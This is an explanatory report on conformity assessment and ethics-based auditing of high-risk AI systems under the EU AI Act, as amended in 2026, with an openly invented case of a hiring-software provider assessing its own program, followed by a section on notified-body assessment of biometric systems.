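# Conformity assessment and ethics-based auditing of AI systems under the EU AI Act

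## What conformity assessment and ethics-based auditing are

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a product meets the legal requirements for sale. Makers of toys, lifts and medical devices have gone through it in the European Union for decades. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which extends the procedure to certain AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people who want a loan. Researchers, consultants and a few companies developed ethics-based auditing to check an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated ethical principles such as fairness or respect for human autonomy. Some researchers have since designed ethics-based procedures specifically to carry out the legal assessment. There is much less research on whether either kind of check improves AI systems.

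### The EU's model of product law

Until the 1980s, European legislators tried to write the technical details of products into law, and negotiations could take years. In 1985 the national governments agreed on the New Approach, under which the law contains only essential requirements. These describe a result, such as that a toy must not choke a child. European standards organisations, private bodies whose committees consist largely of industry experts, then work out the details, such as how small a part may be and how to test it. A standard they write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard. Following it is voluntary, but once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a manufacturer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity. This means the authorities must assume that the product meets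 the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

The next step is the assessment, which a toy maker can do alone if it has followed harmonised standards throughout. Otherwise, a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work, must examine a specimen. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, and the product can be sold in every member state. The mark is the maker's own statement, although shoppers tend to take it for an official seal of approval, and usually no public official has looked at the product beforehand. National market surveillance authorities inspect goods already on sale and can order dangerous ones to be withdrawn.

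The AI Act reuses almost all of this machinery. Its essential requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of training and test data, write technical documentation, have the system keep logs, supply proper instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils those requirements (the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The provider is responsible for the assessment. It is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An employer or bank that only uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties. Depending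 on the system, the provider either does the assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control, or goes to a notified body. Systems that meet harmonised standards are presumed to conform here too, but the standards organisations had published only one such standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

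Product law developed around injuries and fires. The AI Act also aims to protect health and safety, but it adds fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, which are much harder to test for. An inspector can drop a toy's loose parts into a small cylinder and see whether they fit. But whether a hiring system discriminates depends on who applies, what the job is, and which statistical measure of discrimination is used, and the Act does not specify one. Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand to suit the system's purpose, and to reduce the risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". Under internal control, the provider therefore chooses the metric, sets the threshold and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Detailed standards would narrow that freedom, which is one reason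 their absence matters so much.

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most regulators elsewhere had issued. Compliance with the EU's rules is mandatory, but they leave the question of how much unfairness is acceptable nearly as open as the guidelines did.

### Which systems count as high-risk

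Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment. *Article 6*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the basic rule for classification, under which a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

One way an AI system can be classified as high-risk is through the product it belongs to. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if those laws also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. Annex I covers medical devices, lifts, toys and pressure equipment, among others. Software that helps to steer a surgical robot would be a typical case. The requirement for third-party assessment ties the classification to judgements that legislators made about the product, often long before anybody thought of putting AI in it. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues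 argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that this reliance on older law produces a risk classification that takes too little account of the risks peculiar to AI. They work at Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessment bodies, so they know these procedures first-hand.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since amended the Act to narrow this route. Features that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Most of the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission is to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation.

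Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives the examples of exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, none of which is likely to injure anyone physically. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification begins with the intended purpose specified by the provider. The same text-ranking program can therefore be high-risk if its provider sells it for sorting CVs but not if it is sold for sorting recipes.

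Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out again. A provider may treat a system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and its job is a modest one. The Act recognises four such jobs:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
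- preparing the ground for an assessment in one of the Annex III areas.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate traits such as reliability or performance at work. A program that scores individual applicants on their personal data therefore stays high-risk, even if its vendor describes its role as minor. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. An authority can demand the reasons, but nobody has to approve them first. The Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, it was still collecting comments on a draft in July.

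General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not undergo conformity assessment, because the Act regulates them in a separate chapter. The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is also separate from conformity assessment. It requires certain deployers, mainly public bodies, to assess the effects of their own use of a system.

### Ethics-based auditing

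By 2019 more than 75 organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI. The guidelines agreed to a surprising degree, mostly on doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, acting justly and being able to explain what a system does. But they were hard to use. Software developers told interviewers that ethics mattered in principle but had little to do with their daily problems, and a company could pick whichever principles fitted what it was already doing.

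Ethics-based auditing is a structured process in which an auditor assesses whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with given ethical principles or norms. The entity can be a technical system, a department or even a person. The auditor can use principles from various sources, such as the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, the recommendation on AI that the OECD adopted in the same year, or the audited company's own code. This makes the method flexible, but the value of a clean result depends on the principles used, and a company with an undemanding code can pass easily.

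Publishing a code of conduct does not replace an audit, because an auditor needs evidence that people follow the code. Certification also differs from an audit, because it requires a third party to issue a formal document attesting to a certain status, while an audit may produce only an internal memo.

In an internal audit, the organisation's own staff assess the system. They can usually examine the code and data and talk to the colleagues who made the decisions, but they are paid by the organisation they are judging. For the audit to be meaningful, they have to work outside the normal chain of command, so that the manager responsible for the product cannot edit the findings. External auditors may come from an accounting firm, a specialised start-up, a university or a public authority. They are freer to report bad news, though an auditor hired by the company still depends on it for access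 and perhaps for the next contract. Auditors who work without the company's consent avoid that dependence, but they are often limited to feeding the system inputs and recording its outputs.

Audits also differ in whether they examine the AI system or the organisation behind it. For hiring software, an auditor of the system might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores, read the source code, or collect figures on who eventually got the jobs. An auditor of the organisation would ask who approved the software, who has the authority to switch it off, and what happened to the last ten complaints. Each audit can miss problems the other would find, because a firm with excellent procedures can still release a biased model, and a model that passes every test in isolation can still do harm if someone set it the wrong task. Many serious software failures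 start with that mistake. The AI Act covers both the system, which the technical documentation describes, and the organisation, whose policies and procedures make up the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

### Ethical principles and legal requirements

A conformity assessment checks an AI system against requirements set by legislators, and a provider may not lawfully sell a system that fails them. The parties to an ethics-based audit choose its baseline, and managers need not act on the findings. The law requires a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market and a new one after a substantial modification, while an ethics-based audit can take place at any point, including years into use.

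Ethics-based auditing also covers more than conformity assessment does. Its advocates mostly see it as going beyond compliance to examine conduct that is legal but open to objection. For example, an insurer might lawfully set prices using a variable that most of its customers would call unfair. A conformity assessment would not stop this, but an ethics-based audit might at least prompt discussion of it.

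In practice, conformity assessment and ethics-based auditing overlap considerably, partly because the Act and the ethical guidelines have some common origins. The Commission's expert group listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and several of them (human oversight, robustness, data governance, transparency) have close counterparts in Articles 10 to 15 of the Act. Environmental well-being has no close counterpart in those articles, and the Act treats it mainly as a subject for voluntary codes of conduct. The evidence overlaps even more than the principles, since both processes can use test results broken down by group, a record of where the data came from and a note of who decided what.

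Both procedures also face a choice that evidence cannot settle, between equal error rates and equal selection rates. Suppose that half of the applicants in group A and 30% of those in group B are qualified for a job. A hiring system picks 80% of the qualified people and 10% of the unqualified people in each group. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but it selects 45% of group A and 31% of group B. If a system picks a share *t* of the qualified and a share *f* of the unqualified, and a proportion *p* of the group is qualified, it selects *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* of that group. When *p* differs between the groups, error rates and selection rates can both be equal only if *t* = *f*, which makes the system useless because it picks qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more. An ethics-based audit can make that choice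 explicit, and a conformity assessment can oblige the provider to document it, but neither can determine which choice is right.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which became part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the Official Journal does not support that date. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original first deadline. Parliament voted 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions,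 according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

The rules are now due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, no provider is yet legally required to carry out the assessment.

Legislators explained the delay in the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation. The standards were late, as were the alternative specifications and guidance, and many member states had not set up the authorities to run the system. The legislators argued that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs by more than the date was worth. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents assessment companies, said that many states had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating authorities, and that no assessment body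 could become a notified body until they did so. The council's members hope to sell these assessments, so they had little to gain from exaggerating the obstacles.

Agustín Reyna, director general of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the Commission's proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" and wanted legislators to make compliance easier without cutting consumer rights (Euronews, 2025). He was speaking of the proposal as a whole, and a delay does not in itself remove any requirement. Raposo (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too strict and that the EU has only gained time.

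Article 111(2), a less conspicuous provision, gives Reyna's charge some force. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply stays outside them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that lawfully sells a single copy before that date can therefore go on selling the same model without any assessment. A hiring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 may never need one, and the postponement has given providers sixteen more months to bring such systems to market. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

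## A hiring system assessed by its own provider

Velden, a Belgian company, and all the figures about it are invented for this example. It has 80 employees, yearly sales of €12 million and a program that ranks job applicants, which it trained on 400,000 past applications. The program estimates from each application how likely a recruiter would be to invite that person to an interview, then lists the applicants from most to least likely. Velden will first sell the program in March 2028, three months after the rules for Annex III systems start to apply, so it cannot rely on the exception for systems already on the market. The legal duties are real and follow the AI Act as amended in 2026, in the version that Osborne Clarke reproduces.

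### Why the program is high-risk

Point 4 of Annex III covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, expressly including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. Velden's sales manager still wants to use the exemption in Article 6(3), arguing that the program only does preparatory work because a recruiter makes every decision.

The argument fails because the program profiles applicants, and the exemption never covers profiling. It would be weak even without that rule, because a recruiter with 300 applications and time for 40 will read the top 40, so the order of the list determines which applications get read.

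Velden could claim the exemption anyway and hope that nobody checks, but it would have to register the program in the EU database and name the condition it relied on. Until 2026 it would also have had to publish a short summary of its reasons, but the EU deleted that requirement to save providers money. An outsider can now see that a company has claimed an exemption for a "preparatory task" but not why the company thinks it qualifies.

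### Risk management and data

Article 9 requires Velden to manage risks for as long as the program is in use. The company lists the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates their probability and severity, adds any that emerge later, and takes measures against them. It should first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It should then control those it cannot remove, and give employers the information and, where appropriate, the training they need.

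The evidence for Article 9 is mainly a risk register. One of Velden's entries concerns employers who reject everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. The instructions forbid this, but Article 9 also covers misuse that a provider can reasonably foresee, and this misuse is very easy to foresee. Velden first planned a warning in the manual. Its designers then pointed out that they could make a cut-off harder to apply by hiding the scores and showing only the ranking, so the warning alone would not have been enough. Another entry concerns apprenticeships, because some applicants are 16 and providers must consider whether their systems are likely to harm people under 18.

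The longest entry is about discrimination. Recruiters have often preferred men for warehouse jobs, and a program trained on their decisions may have learned the same preference. Velden has to choose a metric and a limit before it tests for this. It decides to measure how often the program places a suitable applicant in the lower half of the list, and it allows this rate to differ by at most 5 percentage points between women and men.

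Experienced recruiters then read 6,000 applications without seeing the program's ranking, and judge 1,000 men and 800 women suitable. The program misses 90 of these men (9%) and 120 of these women (15%). The difference is 6 points, so it fails. Velden's engineers find that the program gives lower rankings to people with gaps in their employment, which are more common among women. They remove that input and retrain the program. They also need new applications for the second test, because the Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation, and the first set stopped being independent once they used it to change the program. In a new sample of the same size and make-up, the program misses 95 suitable men (9.5%) and 96 suitable women (12%), a difference of 2.5 points.

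Whether the program passes depends on how Velden applies the 5-point limit. With samples of this size, the margin of error is about 2.9 points either way, so the true gap could be as large as 5.4 points. The program passes if the limit applies to the measured gap, but fails if Velden wants to be 95% sure that the true gap is below 5 points. Article 9 requires "probabilistic thresholds" but does not specify how sure a provider must be, so Velden also decides this for itself, and it would be wise to do so before seeing the results.

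Article 10 requires Velden to document where the program's data came from, how it cleaned and labelled them, what it assumes they measure, and what is missing. Velden must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. The assumption about what the data measure is awkward for Velden because its training data record whether a recruiter invited an applicant, and the company has used this as a stand-in for whether the applicant was good. If Velden is honest, it will acknowledge in its file that these are different and explain what it did about the difference, for example by having the second group of recruiters judge the test applications independently.

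The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and they must reflect the place and setting in which employers will use the program. Only 3,000 of the 400,000 applications come from Germany. Velden can collect more German applications or leave Germany out of the intended purpose for now. Under Article 42, a program trained and tested on data that reflect the place and setting of its use is presumed to meet that requirement.

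Testing for racial discrimination is harder, because Velden has to know applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as a special category of data. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026 to replace a similar rule in Article 10, lets providers process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from third parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The article already applies, so providers can start testing before the high-risk rules take effect.

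Suppose 60 suitable applicants in Velden's sample volunteer that they belong to an ethnic minority, and the program misses nine of them. The miss rate in the sample is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%, a range that is nearly useless for checking a 5-point limit. Velden would need data on many more people, and every extra record is harder to justify under the strict necessity test.

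### Documentation and logs

Under Article 11, Velden has to write the technical documentation before the first sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. Velden must describe:

- the program, its intended purpose and how it fits with other software;
- how the company built it, including the main design choices, the data and any trade-offs;
- the tests, with logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
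- its accuracy overall and for specific groups, and its foreseeable side effects;
- why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate;
- the risk management system, later changes, and the plan for monitoring the program in use.

The file also contains a list of the harmonised standards that Velden followed and a copy of its declaration of conformity. Where Velden followed no such standard, it must explain in detail how it met the requirements by other means. Since 2026, all small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps, may use a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. A company of 80 people qualifies. Velden may present the information more simply on this form but must still cover every element in Annex IV.

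The requirement to justify the metrics is probably the most important item on the list for this program, because Velden must explain why it compared miss rates rather than, say, the proportions of women and men ranked near the top. An inspector who disagrees with that choice can then respond to Velden's reasons.

Article 12 requires the program to record events automatically. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the program after sale, and follow its operation at the employer's end. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end time of each use, but not for hiring software. Velden records the vacancy, the program version, each applicant's position in the ranking and whether the recruiter changed it, and encodes the applicants' names. It files a description and a sample of these records so that an inspector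 can check whether they are enough to reconstruct a disputed ranking.

Providers and employers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. For a hiring program, six months may be too short, since an applicant may not suspect discrimination until after several rejections. Velden chooses two years and records its reasons, which must also satisfy data protection law.

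### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13, on transparency, requires instructions for use that tell the deployer, here the employer, the program's purpose, its limits, the accuracy to expect, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must cover performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". Velden tells employers that the program misses 9.5% of suitable men and 12% of suitable women, or roughly one suitable applicant in ten, and warns that it has not tested the program on machine-translated applications.

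Velden does not give these instructions to applicants. Anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the program's output can ask the employer to explain the program's role and the main elements of the decision. But the employer can explain only what it understands, so the quality of the explanation depends largely on how well Velden wrote the instructions.

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The recruiter should understand what the program can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and be able to ignore or reverse that output or stop the program. The article also refers to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Velden can easily add a button that re-sorts the list by when applications arrived, but it will find it much harder to show that recruiters will notice when the ranking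 is wrong.

As a test, Velden gives 40 recruiters a ranked list in which it has deliberately put a plainly strong applicant near the bottom, and only 12 notice. The designers then change the screen so that every recruiter first sees a few applications drawn at random from the lower half. In a new group of 40 recruiters, 26 find the misplaced applicant, which is a large improvement, though 14 still miss her. A provider that described the override button without testing it would have less evidence in its file, but it is not obvious from the wording of Article 14 that the file would be unlawful.

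### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. In the second test, Velden's program placed 1,609 of the 1,800 suitable applicants (89%) in the upper half of the list. A random order would have placed about half of them there. The figure depends on which applicants the recruiters judged suitable, so Velden should report how often the recruiters disagreed with one another.

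To test robustness against errors and inconsistencies, Velden submits the same applications as PDF and Word files. It finds that 4% move by more than five places in a list of 100, apparently because the program misreads some tables. Velden also has to guard against feedback loops. If the program kept learning from recruiters' invitations, it would soon be learning from its own rankings, because recruiters mostly invite the people it puts at the top. Velden therefore stops all learning between releases and retrains the program only on applications that recruiters judged without seeing a ranking.

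The cybersecurity provisions cover both inputs designed to fool the system and attacks on the training data. Applicants have a motive to submit such inputs, and a well-known trick is to paste the words of the job advertisement into a CV in white text, which a program can read but a person cannot see. When Velden adds such text to 500 applications, they rise by an average of 22 places in a list of 100. After the engineers write a filter, the average rise is one place. If the program also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 provided it meets the relevant conditions of that act.

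### Requirements without numbers

Articles 9 to 15 set no minimum level of performance. The numbers the Act does give Velden are periods of time, such as six months for keeping logs. Each phrase in the table below leaves the provider to choose a limit and defend it. The last column gives looser limits that another invented company might choose for a similar program.

| Wording in the Act | Velden's limit | A looser limit |
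|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" (Article 9) | Miss rates for women and men differ by at most 5 points | They differ by at most 10 points |
| "Sufficiently representative" data (Article 10) | At least 10,000 applications from each country of sale | A suitable mix of jobs, with no minimum for each country |
| "Effectively overseen" (Article 14) | 60% of recruiters notice a misplaced applicant | All recruiters complete an online course |
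| "Appropriate level of accuracy" (Article 15) | 85% of suitable applicants in the upper half | Better than the employer's previous method |
| "As resilient as possible" (Article 15) | Hidden text moves an application by at most 2 places in 100 | A filter against the tricks already known |

Velden's first version, with its 6-point gap, would have passed under the looser limit for Article 9, and nobody would have had a reason to remove the input about employment gaps. There is good reason not to write a single limit into the law, because an error rate that is tolerable for sorting job applications would be absurd for dispatching ambulances. But without one, an applicant's protection against discrimination depends a good deal on which company wrote the software.

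### The three checks in Annex VI

Once the evidence is in place, Velden can carry out the conformity assessment. The internal control procedure in Annex VI is barely half a page long and contains three checks.

Velden first checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17. The article lists 13 aspects the system must cover, including procedures for design, testing and data management, a plan for handling changes, incident reporting, and an accountability framework that makes named managers responsible for each part. The European standard EN 18286 explains how to build such a system. Smaller companies may scale theirs to their size. In 2026 the European Union also let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version that had been open only to the smallest firms. These companies must still be rigorous enough to make their AI systems comply.

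For the second check, Velden uses the technical documentation to assess whether the program meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15. Researchers have developed procedures to structure this work, such as capAI, which has its own checklist. The third check is whether Velden's design and development process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match the documentation. This check is the most likely to catch an ordinary mistake, such as documenting that the engineers removed the input about employment gaps when the version ready for sale is an older one that still uses it.

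Annex VI does not require the checkers to be independent of those who built the program. Velden gives the job to its compliance manager and an engineer from another team. A smaller company might have nobody to ask except the developer.

### Declaration, CE mark and registration

A manager then signs the EU declaration of conformity, which Velden issues under its sole responsibility. The declaration identifies the program and states that the program complies with the Act and with EU data protection law. Because Velden sells the program online, it displays a digital CE mark that users can easily reach from the program's interface. If a notified body took part in an assessment, its identification number follows the mark. Buyers can therefore tell from a missing number that the provider did the assessment alone, though few are likely to know this.

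Velden must also register itself and the program in the EU database before the first sale. The public entry includes the program's intended purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the declaration, and the instructions for use, so a journalist or a rejected applicant can look up the accuracy figures that Velden declared. The database does not include the test reports or the rest of the technical documentation. Velden must keep these, the declaration, and the documents about its quality management system available to the authorities for ten years after the program goes on the market.

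### After the first sale

Article 72 requires a provider to monitor its system throughout its lifetime. Velden must collect and analyse data on how the program performs, and check whether it still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission was going to prescribe a binding template for the plan, but the 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union reasoned that this would let providers fit the plan to their own organisation.

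Monitoring a hiring program is difficult because employers rarely learn anything about the people they turned down. If the program ranks a good applicant 180th and nobody reads her application, no record will show that she was good. Velden needs to know the miss rate but cannot learn it from ordinary sales and usage data. Its plan therefore asks 20 employers to have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked applications every three months. The plan's weakest point may be that employers have to agree to the extra work. The Act requires deployers to monitor the system according to the instructions and inform the provider where relevant, but it does not expressly oblige them to take part in experiments.

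Providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination at work. Suppose an employer tells Velden on 3 May that the program has been ranking down applicants who mention maternity leave. Velden must report this as soon as it establishes that the program probably caused the breach, and by 18 May at the latest, because the general limit is 15 days. Shorter limits apply to deaths, widespread infringements and serious disruptions to critical infrastructure. Velden must then investigate, but it may not first alter the program in a way that could hide the cause. It must also immediately bring the program back into conformity, or else withdraw, disable or recall it.

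A provider that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and since 2026 also for small mid-caps, the lower amount applies. Velden's maximum is therefore €360,000, or 3% of its €12 million turnover, while a group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined €60 million for the same breach. Velden could separately be fined up to €120,000 for giving an authority misleading information. An order to take the program off the market would probably hurt Velden more than either fine.

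### Changes that require a new assessment

A substantial modification is a change after the first sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with Articles 9 to 15 or alters the system's intended purpose. It requires a new conformity assessment.

Suppose in 2029 Velden replaces its ranking model with a large language model from another supplier. The list on the recruiter's screen looks the same, but the miss rates, the response to hidden text and the reasons for each ranking may all differ. Velden did not plan for this change in its first assessment, and the change affects compliance, so the company has to repeat the Annex VI assessment.

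In the second example, Velden leaves the model unchanged but adds a screen that ranks an employer's existing staff so that managers can decide whom to make redundant. Annex III covers that use as well, but Velden assessed the program only for recruitment. The new screen changes the intended purpose and requires a new assessment. If an employer built such a screen itself, it would become the provider under Article 25 and would have to do the assessment. Velden would then have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give the employer the technical access it needed.

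By contrast, a system that continues to learn can change without a new assessment if the provider defined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This sensibly avoids a full assessment after every small update, but it also gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modifications, and how broad these descriptions can be will depend largely on how specific the guidelines require them to be.

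### What compliance costs

The best-known official estimates are from April 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. It predicted that by 2025 meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, and verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. Users such as employers would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where it was needed.

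The cost is much higher for a company without a quality management system. A study for the Commission, also from 2021, estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. The initial cost alone would be 1.6% to 2.8% of Velden's yearly sales, and the upper figure is not far below the largest fine it could face for ignoring the obligation. All these estimates are for the original proposal, and legislators have since changed the requirements and added the simplified rules for smaller companies, so the figures are only a rough guide to what Velden would pay in 2028.

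### Whether providers can judge themselves

One objection to internal control is that Velden judged its own program, and a failed test would have delayed its own sales. No outsider has to read the file before the first employer uses the program. Velden had to take this lenient route. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires internal control for systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and exam marking.

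The objection is even stronger for the period after the assessment. Under Annex VII, a notified body that approves a provider's quality management system must carry out periodic audits, but Annex VI has no comparable requirement. Velden verifies its own quality management system at the time of the assessment. It must then keep that system running and monitor the program, but no outside assessor is due to check. A company can have excellent procedures in 2028, lose its compliance manager in 2029, and continue to display the same CE mark.

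Defenders of internal control can argue that an outside assessment would add fees and delays to compliance costs that are already high for a small company. Assessors are also scarce, partly because many countries were late in setting up the authorities that designate them. The list of codes that the European Union adopted in 2026 to define what each notified body may assess has categories for regulated products and biometric systems, but none for hiring. If the law suddenly required a certificate for every hiring program, providers could be left waiting with no one available to assess them.

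An outside assessor would also have a conflict of interest, because Annex VII generally lets providers choose any notified body, so the assessor would be judging its own customer. The Act also sets no numerical limit that the assessor could hold Velden to. The assessor could reject a 5-point limit as too generous, but it would have to justify that from the same vague wording Velden relied on.

The other part of the defence is that public authorities can check later, and their powers are considerable on paper. Market surveillance authorities can demand the full documentation and the training and test data, as well as the source code if they need it to assess conformity and other methods have proved insufficient. If a program does not comply, they can order the provider to correct it or take it off the market, normally within 15 working days at most. Anyone can complain to them. Bodies that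 enforce equality law can obtain the documents through them, and can ask for technical tests if the documents are not enough. Velden's signed and dated test reports would make it hard for the company to deny in 2031 what it knew in 2028.

These powers work well for products such as toys and heaters, which cause noticeable injuries. A rejected applicant usually receives only a brief email. She does not know where the program ranked her or how it treated the other 299 people, and she may not suspect a problem. The authority must evaluate a system when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, but the evidence that hiring software is biased tends to be in the provider's own files. Authorities can make a reasoned request for those files before a problem becomes public, so inspecting a sample of hiring systems each year would give them much of the evidence they lack. Inspections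 require staff who can read a test report critically, and countries that struggled to designate their authorities on time may have few such staff.

Under Article 43(6), the European Commission can later bring hiring systems and the rest of points 2 to 8 under assessment by notified bodies, in whole or in part. It must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The first will be hard to judge if the main evidence is files that providers wrote about themselves and nobody else has read.

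## Biometric systems and regulated products assessed by outside bodies

Velden could sell its hiring program without showing it to anyone outside the company, but most providers of biometric systems will have to go to a notified body, at least at first. So will many makers of products such as medical devices, because the laws on those products already required an outside assessment before the AI Act. A notified body reads the provider's file, can demand data and run its own tests, and is normally paid by the provider.

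### When a biometric system needs a notified body

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A remote identification system identifies people at a distance without their participation, for example by comparing passers-by with a watch list. A categorisation system sorts people by sensitive or protected characteristics inferred from their bodies or behaviour, and an emotion recognition system infers what they feel or intend. Point 1 does not cover software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, such as the face check that unlocks a phone. The Act also bans some biometric uses, including most emotion recognition at work and in schools.

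Under Article 43(1), a provider may use internal control for a high-risk biometric system only if it has applied harmonised standards for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, or common specifications. Common specifications are detailed rules that the European Commission can adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. The provider must go to a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied a standard only in part, or if it has not applied available specifications. Where the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, only the restricted part needs outside assessment. A provider that qualifies for internal control may still choose a notified body, perhaps because its customers want a certificate.

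EN 18286, still the only harmonised standard in October 2026, does not cover the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Unless more standards or common specifications are published before 2 December 2027, every new biometric system on the list will need a notified body from that day. Once the standards are complete, a provider that applies them in full will be able to assess its own face recognition system. This is presumably because a detailed standard leaves the provider less to decide. That is a fair argument only if the standards set limits on error rates, rather than just describing how to choose them.

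The provider can usually choose its notified body, but if police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes that role. For EU institutions this is the European Data Protection Supervisor. For police and migration authorities it is the national data protection authority, or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. The authority does not depend on the provider for business, but it must later supervise the system it approved and may be slow to admit its own mistake. The rule also applies only to assessments under Annex VII, so once the standards are complete, a company that sells face recognition to the police could avoid the authority's assessment by choosing internal control.

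### The assessment under Annex VII

Suppose a company sells cameras that check football stadium visitors against photographs of 200 banned fans. Annex VII prescribes the steps the company would have to take.

The company first applies to a notified body for approval of its quality management system. The application lists the AI systems covered and includes the technical documentation for each. It also contains documents on every aspect in Article 17 and a description of how the company keeps its procedures adequate and effective. The company must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which prevents it from applying to several at once and choosing the most favourable result. It can still pick one with a reputation for leniency, or try another after a refusal, although a notified body has to inform the others when it refuses an approval.

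The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17 and gives its reasons. After approval, the company must keep following its own procedures. It must also tell the notified body if it intends to change them or to add another AI system to the list, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment.

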